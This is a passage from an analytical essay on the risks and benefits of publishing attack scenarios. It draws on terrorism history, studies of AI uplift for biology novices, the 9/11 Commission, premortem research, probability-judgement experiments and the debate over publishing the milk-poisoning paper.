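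Past serious attempts are also too few to reveal much about the next one. Leitenberg counted Aum's and al-Qaeda's biological programmes as the two most serious by terrorist groups. If every such programme had a 20 per cent chance of success, both would still fail 64 per cent of the time. He recognised one clear success by a non-state group, a religious commune's 1984 attack in Oregon, which made people ill but was far from a catastrophe.

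Leitenberg set aside the letter attacks of autumn 2001 because they were still unsolved when he wrote. The letters contained a professionally prepared biological agent that killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory. Such a person already has the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked, and may need only an idea or a reason to attack. A rule for public lists has to account for readers like him.

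In 2005 Gerald Epstein, a biological security specialist, told Congress that defenders should not plan around what terrorists could do that year, because the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" put biological weapons within reach of people who wanted to use them. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" means a longer time than "several" years. Twenty years later, al-Qaeda had still not carried out a successful attack of this kind on the United States, as Harmouch acknowledges. Leitenberg has been right so far, but a post on a public list stays there, so its author has to consider what attackers may be able to do later as well as what they can do now.

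### Whether terrorists want to kill as many people as possible

Most terrorists may lack neither ideas nor skill. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that killing people is usually not what they care about most. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks from 1968 to 2004, only 35 per cent injured anyone. Terrorist groups often have money and years to prepare, yet they keep choosing difficult, unreliable methods over simple ones that would kill more people. Gwern reasons that one group might do this out of stupidity, but when nearly all of them do it for generations, they probably want something else.

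Gwern considers whether terrorists choose spectacular attacks for propaganda, since these get more attention than deadlier but duller ones. He doubts that propaganda is a sufficient explanation, because a slow campaign of unexplained killings would terrify people too. He prefers a social explanation, that people join terrorist groups for comradeship and excitement, while the most effective plans would require years of lonely, boring work. On this view, most terrorists would not use a better idea from a mailing list, because they already ignore more effective plans.

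The argument depends on terrorists knowing about the simpler methods. If they don't, their poor record is evidence that ideas are scarce, as Yudkowsky thought. As evidence that they do know, Gwern quotes an analysis showing that jihadist propagandists had noticed how much damage simple attacks could do and had urged their followers to carry them out. But if the propagandists had to keep urging this, many of their followers presumably hadn't absorbed it.

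The argument is also about typical terrorists, but people who worry about catastrophe worry about exceptional ones, such as Aum, which wanted mass death. If one in a million people able to cause a catastrophe also wants to, the expected number of such people is 0.01 when 10,000 people have the ability and 10 when 10 million do.

### Whether attackers copy each other

A third kind of evidence comes from research on whether attacks are contagious. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated from American records that a mass killing with firearms made another more likely for about 13 days, and that each one led to at least 0.3 more on average. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek disputed this in 2018. They found that mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013 clustered over short periods no more than chance would produce.

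Even if Towers and colleagues are right, we can learn little from their result about whether attackers lack ideas. Someone who hears about a shooting already knows that guns kill people, but he may learn that a person like him has done it and become famous, which would affect his motive. To show that publicity spreads methods, researchers would need to find that attackers switch to a method after hearing about it and would not have switched otherwise.

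In a 1986 study of aircraft hijackings between 1968 and 1972, Robert Holden found that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts, while unsuccessful ones did not. His result suggests that imitators look for proof that a method works. A scenario on a mailing list offers no such proof, so it should prompt fewer imitators than a successful attack.

Al-Zawahiri's message is a possible exception. By his account, officials' warnings interested al-Qaeda in a weapon without any successful attack to copy. Tenet's account is that al-Qaeda was imitating Aum, but Aum's biological attacks had failed, so al-Qaeda would have been drawn to biological weapons by the publicity around Aum's chemical attack. In neither account does al-Qaeda pick a good method from a list of possibilities, as critics of worst-case brainstorming fear attackers will.

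### What AI does for novices

The record so far suggests that skill has been much scarcer than ideas for the most complex weapons. AI could change this by giving unskilled people the help that Aum's scientists needed. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more people can do with AI than with the internet alone.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants worked for up to eight weeks on tasks chosen to represent skills with both beneficial and harmful uses.

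In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate was also too uncertain to show whether AI helped at all. The AI group did tend to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

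This surprised people who had seen how well AI did on written tests. A co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), noted that one model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI helps much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biological tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

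Tacit knowledge again seems to explain part of the gap between the two results, since AI helped people answer questions but did little for their work at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the trial's transcripts, found that the models had often given participants wrong advice, so some people had failed because they followed bad instructions and not only because they lacked practice. It also found that models from 2026 gave much more accurate advice. Better advice won't necessarily produce better laboratory work, but the 2025 result is now a poor guide to what AI can do for a novice.

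| Study | People or records studied | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, randomised | Laboratory, 2025 models | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices with AI and novices with only the internet | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Transcripts from the laboratory trial | Advice the models gave | Often wrong in 2025, more accurate in 2026 |

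Other scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience. Their argument rests on expert judgement, but experts predicted the results of the 2025 trial poorly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast those results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, overestimated the most, with a median of 40 per cent.

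The same survey gives a rough idea of how much ability matters. The forecasters' median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. If a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore slightly more than double the estimated risk, which makes sense if many people would still lack the intent, materials or ideas. The estimate also includes accidents, many of which would involve trained scientists, whose abilities the trial would not measure.

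Machines may eventually do more of the manual work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) describes an automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Such a laboratory could reduce the skill its users need. But people still built it, stocked it and stepped in when equipment failed, and nobody has shown that it lets a novice do dangerous work.

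### How cheaper skill changes the cost of a post

Suppose that 100 people who want to cause mass harm will read an attack scenario at some point while it is in the archive. The formula at the start of this section gives the number of extra attacks to expect:

| Expected extra attacks (all figures invented) | 9 in 10 already had the idea | 1 in 10 already had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 could carry it out | 0.01 | 0.09 |
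| 1 in 100 could carry it out | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When ability is scarce, Crocker and Yudkowsky disagree over whether to expect 0.01 or 0.09 attacks. Those figures rise to 0.1 and 0.9 if AI makes ability ten times as common. Their disagreement about attackers' imagination therefore matters more as skill spreads, even if neither of them learns anything new.

AI could also make posting less harmful, because it can supply ideas as well as skill. If a widely available model would suggest the same attack to anyone who asked, a post would add little, and the case would move towards the left-hand column. But a would-be attacker has to think to ask, and the model has to answer. Al-Zawahiri could have found his books at any time before 1999, but by his own account he started looking only after his enemies drew his attention to the subject.

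Most of this evidence concerns biological weapons, where lack of skill has been the main obstacle. It was less of an obstacle to a cheap and simple attack of the kind Jones described, so AI changes less there. AI makes the most difference to scenarios that people posted freely because nobody outside a government laboratory could have used them. A list that allowed such posts in 2001 may have done no harm at the time, but the posts are still in its archive, and the people who wrote them were relying on a shortage of skill that may not last.

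## Does imagining the worst improve judgement and defence?

A published scenario can protect people only if it helps defenders judge or prepare better. Supporters of worst-case brainstorming usually assume it does. They can cite the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, which blamed the American government for a failure of imagination. But the inquiry also found that several officials had imagined something very similar, with little effect.

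### What the 9/11 Commission found

*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The Commission noted that people don't usually associate bureaucracies with imagination, and wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" its use.

Several people had already considered that aircraft could be used as weapons. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, led a paper exercise in which terrorists used a stolen plane this way. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need instructions from the president and had no procedure for getting those instructions, and the exercise ended without a clear answer. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among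 a few possible plots. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at the military's air defence command considered including a hijacked airliner in an exercise, then dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

The Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". The harder task was to test such scenarios and act on them. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed methods for this, which mostly shared four steps: thinking about how a surprise attack might happen, identifying the signs that would precede it, collecting intelligence on those signs, and adopting defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really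 tried". It found no evidence that anyone regularly applied them to al-Qaeda, except to its interest in unconventional weapons.

The Commission believed that analysts who worked through the plot from al-Qaeda's side would soon have noticed that it needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, which al-Qaeda had never had. Officials could then have watched for suspicious people seeking flight training. In July 2001 the FBI produced a report about such training in Arizona, and in August it arrested Moussaoui, the struggling student at the Minnesota flight school. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". None of this affected the warnings, because nobody had set up the warning system to look for flight training. The most useful result of the exercise would therefore have been a short list of things to watch for, which imagining a dramatic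 plot does not by itself produce.

The Commission, unlike officials in 2001, knew which scenario had come true, and it acknowledged the danger of hindsight. Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reported threats. Watching for signs also takes a lot of work. If officials drew up 200 scenarios, and 50 innocent people a year showed the telltale sign for each, they would have 10,000 false alarms to check a year.

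Officials did fail to imagine one thing, the scale of the attacks. A week before September 11, Richard Clarke sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a memo urging her to imagine the day after a terrorist attack had killed hundreds of Americans. The actual attacks killed thousands. The Commission doubted that either President Clinton or President Bush fully understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. A better sense of the scale might have persuaded them to do more, even if they had guessed the method wrong.

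### Novelists and science-fiction writers

By 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security's "Red Cell" programme was asking outsiders, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to think up plots as a terrorist might. In 2007 the department met science-fiction writers from a group called Sigma to discuss terrorist threats and how to defeat them. Techdirt's *Homeland Security To Discuss Terrorist Scenarios With Sci-Fi Writers* (2007) welcomed the department's interest in unusual ideas, but predicted more pointless measures against the specific plots the writers came up with.

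Richard Clarke's experience shows both the appeal and the limits of using novelists. He told the Commission that his awareness of the danger from aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. But the novels could not give him the authority or money to act on it, and he did not, or could not, get the government to work on protecting aircraft against hijackers or to examine whether its air defences could stop a suicide hijacking.

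From 2020 to 2023, the French armed forces ministry's innovation agency and the Paris university PSL ran Red Team Défense, a group of writers and artists who invented conflicts set between 2030 and 2060. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret.

Neither government seems to have published evidence that a particular scenario changed a decision. Secrecy may partly explain this, since a ministry that changed its plans because of a secret scenario would be unlikely to announce it. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the published French scenarios, because the ministry could have credited those openly. The programmes may still have been useful in ways that outsiders cannot verify, such as making officers more willing to question their assumptions.

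### The premortem and its 30 per cent

Researchers have tested a more modest exercise called the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Before carrying out a plan, a team imagines that the plan has failed completely. Each member writes down possible reasons, and the team changes the plan to address them.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommended premortems for national security after using them on American defence strategies. From 2002 to 2007, Jim Miller led a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. By his account, the sponsors of those concepts learned something new from every premortem. He and Rosenblum did not report how often the sponsors changed anything as a result.

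*The premortem*, by Collins, describes two examples Klein gave of premortems changing decisions. In a military software project, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would run poorly on the laptops used in the field. The developers then adopted a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. In a research project, a premortem revealed that a company review would come before the team had time to prepare its business case, and the manager revised the plan. These examples show that premortems can change decisions, but Klein chose them to promote his method, so they don't show how often this happens.

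Klein's best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. He wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, people in that study gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The study did not measure whether the reasons were any good, so the additional ones may be worthless.

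EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, repeats the mistake in its 2017 report *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, which says the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30 per cent. But EFCOG also collected its own evidence from 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. These took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem. Premortems had produced 313 (74 per cent) of 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers. Later reviews found the rest, and about the same proportion of those were serious.

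These figures show that a premortem quickly produces a list that managers take seriously. They don't show that it works better than another method, because the premortem always came first, before anyone had listed the obvious risks. And EFCOG counted the risks people listed, not the problems that later occurred.

Controlled experiments have mostly measured confidence. In a 2010 study by Elizabeth Veinott and colleagues, which Collins also describes, 178 university students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a response to a computer security breach. These results don't show that the students' judgement improved, because neither study established that they had been overconfident.

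Lower confidence may not lead people to act differently either. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer reported three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, but also more inclined to blame a future failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to take steps to improve their results. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that imagining a disaster will lead people to prevent it, although people predicting sports results have little power over them.

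The most encouraging experiment used experienced people and a real project whose outcome was known. In 2016 Dennis Gallop and colleagues randomly divided 101 programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a naval weapon. Some teams held a premortem and the others held an ordinary brainstorming session. A panel of senior academics scored the results. By Collins's account, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that the real project had missed. The experiment involved only about 17 to 25 teams and should be repeated, but it tested whether people found the right dangers as well as how many they found.

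### Why details make a danger seem more likely

Listing more dangers can also distort people's judgement of how likely harm is. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but people usually judge the longer description to be more probable. Splitting a description into its parts, called *unpacking*, reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered more vivid.

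In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A is:

s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(everything else)]

Unpacking a description usually increases its support, which can make a set of probabilities add up to more than one. Suppose a man considers four possibilities for the next ten years: no major attack, or a first attack of kind A, B or C. He gives "no attack" a support of 6 and each kind of attack a support of 1. Assume that any possibility counts for only half its support when the question does not name it.

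If someone asks him how likely an attack is, without naming any kind, the three kinds together count for 1.5 against 6, so he answers 20 per cent. If someone asks only about kind A, it counts for 1, while the other three possibilities count for half of 8, or 4. He again answers 20 per cent, and he gives the same answer for B and for C:

| Outcome (all figures invented) | One general question | Each outcome asked about separately | Separate answers scaled to 100% |
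|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 80% | 57.1% |
| Attack of kind A | | 20% | 14.3% |
| Attack of kind B | | 20% | 14.3% |
| Attack of kind C | | 20% | 14.3% |
| Any attack | 20% | 60% | 42.9% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Only one of the four outcomes can happen, so his separate answers, which add up to more than 100 per cent, cannot all be right. Scaling them down to total 100 per cent makes them consistent, but the chance of an attack is now more than twice his first answer, although he has learned nothing new. He cannot tell from the theory which answer is closer to the truth. His first answer may have been too low because he had forgotten about kind C.

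Experts make this error too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164 per cent. But when they asked medical students about only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the answers added up to 99 per cent. The error appears when people weigh one specific possibility against several unnamed ones.

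Unpacking can also change what people do. In another of their experiments, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Twenty per cent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned one possible cause, and 32 per cent did when it mentioned five. The experiment can't show which group made the better choice. A list of attack scenarios could presumably affect a security budget in the same way, without new evidence that an attack is coming.

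Redelmeier and colleagues nevertheless recommend unpacking to doctors, because a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early needs to consider the alternatives. They advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. People who discuss attacks seldom do this, and instead describe many ways an attack could succeed but group the ways it could fail into one vague item. A fair comparison would also list obstacles such as the problems with money, materials and staff that made al-Qaeda's biological programme fail. Asking "how many times in 100?" instead of "how likely?" may also help, since Tversky and Koehler found a smaller distortion when people judged frequencies.

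Unpacking can also make an event seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. So a list of outlandish plots, like the one Schneier collected in his contest, might make terrorism in general seem less likely.

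Adding details to a single story can also mislead people. Two events together can never be more probable than either alone, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge them to be. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during 1983. Those who considered the break alone gave it an average probability of 0.14 per cent, while those who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the break gave the combination 0.47 per cent. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, but it also made the story less likely. Anyone who writes a convincing attack scenario adds such reasons at every step.

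### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs. But they also suffered most from considering more possibilities in Tetlock's scenario exercises.

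In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise about whether Quebec would leave Canada. When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic trouble and ill feeling, the average total rose to 1.58, and the foxes' total to 2.09. After the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1 again, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

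The exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), pointed out that foxes who specialised in the subject made this mistake most. A government running a scenario exercise would probably invite people like these, who are knowledgeable and open to unusual ideas.

Probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens, so that part of Tetlock's finding doesn't depend on how events turned out. The rest is open to the objection that Quebec stayed in Canada, so anyone who took secession more seriously was bound to look worse. If Quebec had left, the foxes might have looked wise.

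Scenarios did better in a later experiment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. Some had about 45 minutes of training in building scenarios, some had training in probability, and some had none. The volunteers then forecast political events over several months. Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

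Both scenario training and probability training improved accuracy over the year, and probability training helped more. For people working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 on average without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). But in teams, forecasts made in the last week of a question were slightly worse with scenario training (0.24) than with no training (0.22). In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

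The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Collins's *Better forecasting* explains that the volunteers learned to consider best and worst cases. Their training also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1, two mistakes that Tetlock's foxes made. Scenarios may therefore help people who check them against the rules of probability, though not as much as learning those rules directly. The tournament can't show whether the same is true of catastrophes, because it asked questions that researchers could soon score, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by January.

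### Spending on the worst case

Schneier objects to security that depends on guessing the terrorists' next move partly because it can waste money. In a 2005 column that Adweek quotes, he argued that a government wastes its money if it spends billions protecting one form of transport and terrorists attack another. He preferred to spend on intelligence and investigation, which can stop terrorists "regardless of what their plans are". In his blog's *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"* (2007), he gave a case from Thailand, where militants changed their methods when the authorities blocked the one they had been using.

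How much this matters depends on how easily attackers can switch. Suppose ten kinds of attack are equally likely and together cause an expected $200 million of damage a year. Blocking one kind completely saves $20 million if the attackers who would have used it give up, but nothing if they all switch to another. A measure that reduces the damage from every kind by 10 per cent, such as better emergency care, saves $20 million either way. Schneier's argument does not apply to natural disasters. In the same entries he discussed NASA's complaint that it could not afford the roughly $1 billion needed to find most of the dangerous asteroids. Searching for an asteroid does not change its course, so planning for that specific scenario makes more sense.

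The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with how fear affects people's sense of probability. In an experiment he often cites, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. People dreaded the shock so much that its probability had little effect on what they would pay. Sunstein calls this *probability neglect*, and expects officials to overspend on worst cases that voters can easily picture.

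Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) discusses Vice-President Dick Cheney's view that the United States should respond to a 1 per cent chance of some terrorist catastrophes as if they were certain. This gives the danger 100 times the weight its probability warrants and ignores the harm that the response may do. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that one precaution, driving instead of flying, led to about 1,500 additional American road deaths in the year after September 2001.

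The sociologist Lee Clarke defends worst-case thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006). He argues that experts and officials rely too much on what is probable, and use low probabilities to avoid asking what would happen if their systems failed. He wants them to consider what is possible as well as what is probable. Herman Kahn had given a similar reason for studying nuclear war. The FAA's 1999 paper on hijackings is an example of what worries Clarke. The analysts thought of a suicide hijacking, the kind of attack al-Qaeda carried out in 2001, but judged it unlikely because of a guess about what the group wanted, and did not examine it further. The 9/11 Commission thought a serious examination of that scenario could have led the FAA to strengthen cockpit doors and change crew training, even if suicide hijackings still seemed improbable.

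However, almost anything is possible, so a government cannot divide its budget on the basis of possibility alone. Lee Clarke's approach is better for deciding what to examine, and Sunstein's for deciding how much to spend on it. Examining a scenario takes people a few days, while protecting every building against it might cost billions. The two disagree less than their reputations suggest, since Sunstein also accepts that a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify expensive precautions.

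In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke also described "fantasy documents", plans that organisations produce to reassure the public about disasters they have no real means of handling. A government that hires novelists may likewise look prepared without being better defended.

### Which exercises work

The evidence is strongest for exercises in which a small group examines a particular plan that it has the power to change. Gallop's engineers and the managers at Savannah River did this, but Jones had only thought of an attack, with no plan to improve and no authority over whatever was vulnerable. People in his position can still find a real weakness, but someone else has to fix it.

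Working alone at first also seems to help. EFCOG's instructions have everyone write in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative people don't steer the rest. They also suggest inviting one or two outsiders to challenge the team. Keysor and colleagues cite earlier research which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working separately. In their own second experiment, with 43 students, a group premortem lowered confidence no more than one done alone. People on a mailing list see earlier suggestions before adding their own, so the list loses this advantage unless members write their ideas down beforehand.

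For attacks, the 9/11 Commission's four steps are a better model than a contest for the most frightening plot, because they require analysts to work out what the attackers would need and what defenders could look for. The experiments on judgement suggest that, before anyone spends money, the group should first estimate the overall danger from how often similar things have happened, then compare this estimate with the total from its separate scenarios. If the total is much higher, the group should find out whether it has discovered a new danger or only described a known one in more detail.

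None of this has to be done in public. Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". They feared political damage rather than terrorists. Opponents inside the government might use the list of flaws to attack a strategy, and a leak to the press or Congress might reduce support for it. The secrecy probably made people more candid, but it also means that outsiders have only Miller and Rosenblum's word for how well the method worked.

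## Who gains when a scenario is published?

Miller and Rosenblum could keep their premortems private because the people who could change the plan were in the room. Scientists who foresee a catastrophe often need help from strangers to prevent it, and have to decide how many to tell. Scientists faced this decision in 2005 over a model of an attack on the American milk supply, in 2024 over a warning about a kind of bacterium that nobody has made, and in 2025 over a gap in the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

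### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford's business school, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned the US milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May 2005, but shortly before then Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal to withhold it. He called it a "road map for terrorists" and objected to how much it revealed about weak points, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*.

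The journal held the paper for about a month while it decided whether to publish the calculations. On 30 May, before it had decided, Wein described the attack in a New York Times essay (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2005).

Wein had tried a private warning first. The previous autumn he had discussed the paper with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. When a health official asked for a copy, Wein sent it, heard nothing back, and assumed there was no problem. Crocker had worried in 2001 that an official would lock a warning in a cabinet, and something similar seems to have happened to Wein's paper until it was about to be published. Schneier could fairly say that only a publication date got the health department's attention, though the department responded by asking for silence.

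The department's request came too late to keep the subject quiet. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association later wrote in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* that more than 500 newspapers had carried the story. Lewis and colleagues warn against imposing secrecy late for this reason. The department couldn't have enforced the request anyway because the paper was not classified, as a department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times for *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*.

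The journal published the paper online on 28 June with an editorial by Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president. He argued that publishing the paper would do little harm, since anyone with web access could already find the information in it that would matter to a terrorist. He also thought it could do some good. Many guidelines for protecting food were voluntary, and if the public and state governments knew about the danger, they could help the federal government get companies to follow them.

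The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman said that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences. The complaint is reasonable, but it also suggests why officials lean towards secrecy. People would blame the department for an attack that followed publication, but would probably never notice if keeping the paper secret meant that nobody adopted a safety measure.

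Alberts's argument about the web doesn't answer the worry about attention hazards, which arise even when the facts are public. Detlefsen complained that the debate always seems to end once somebody says that terrorists already know it all. He thought people should also consider copycat criminals and readers who are misguided or mentally ill. He quoted a summary of work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that copycats mostly take techniques rather than motives from the media. This partly supports the view that publicity can supply a method to people who already mean harm. However, the typical copycat in Surette's account is a career criminal who commits property offences, and such a person has little in common with someone who wants to kill thousands.

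Leitenberg and George Smith objected instead that the paper was wrong, and thought experts should rebut it. They estimated that Wein might have overstated the consequences by a factor of a billion. If they were right, the attack would almost certainly have hurt nobody, though such a large gap between the estimates mainly shows how little anyone knew. They sent a rebuttal to the New York Times, which replied that it did not print rebuttals on its opinion page. Publishing a scenario lets other experts correct it, but far fewer people can have seen this correction than the scenario.

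The journal also passed up a chance to correct the paper. During the delay, Alberts learned that dairy companies had improved their processing since 2001, and he acknowledged in his editorial that the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Wein accepted that his figures might need lowering, according to the business school's own account (Stanford GSB, 2005). Yet the journal made no substantive changes, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). This is the hardest part of its decision to defend. Exaggerated warnings seem to have attracted al-Zawahiri, so publishing an estimate that even its author thinks may be too high creates a risk without informing defenders.

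### What the dairy industry changed

Most of the known improvements came before the paper and through private channels. Detlefsen says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the industry about the danger in 2002. In 2004 a research centre of the Department of Transportation wrote a restricted report for dairy companies on their weaknesses. David Acheson, who led the FDA's work on food defence, says that report and continuing discussions led to changes that made the milk supply more secure. In Dairy Foods' *Committed to Security* (2005), three industry bodies called the attack "highly unlikely or impossible" because of the safeguards already in place. They had a commercial reason to say so, but Acheson's account supports their claim that safeguards were in place before the paper appeared.

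Secrecy also hindered the defenders. The FDA's more detailed assessments of food were at first classified, so it couldn't readily show them to the companies that had to act on them. It eventually trained companies to do their own assessments.

Government scientists had also studied this danger in the 1950s and judged it negligible. According to Detlefsen, neither their study nor a more recent one that agreed with it was public, so Wein had to rely on research into other foods. Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Applied and Environmental Microbiology* that they knew of no experimental data for milk. They did the experiment themselves and found the threat lower than expected. If the government had published its results, Wein might have written a less frightening paper, or none.

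It is harder to find anything the paper itself achieved. Wein's essay in Stanford FSI's *From "cow to consumer," milk supply needs better security, says Wein* explains that he wanted strict laws instead of voluntary guidelines. He told Check that publication helps the public put pressure on policy-makers who are slow to act. He asked whether people would pay an extra cent for half a gallon of milk to be rid of the threat. This is a good argument for some publicity, because people can't decide whether to pay for protection from a threat they have never heard of, but that publicity doesn't require printing the model.

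In 2006 Acheson wrote that the FDA had no authority to regulate the security of food. The agency later issued a binding rule on deliberate contamination, which Dairy Foods' *Dairy processing facilities must follow new FDA intentional adulteration rule* explained to the industry. The rule is broadly what Wein had asked for, but officials had been working on the problem since 2001, so it is poor evidence that his paper had any effect.

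### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that make up ordinary life. The New York Times (2024) reported that they feared such a microbe could cause an unstoppable pandemic and called for a ban on research that could lead to its creation. They published a 299-page technical report at the same time. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and estimated that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

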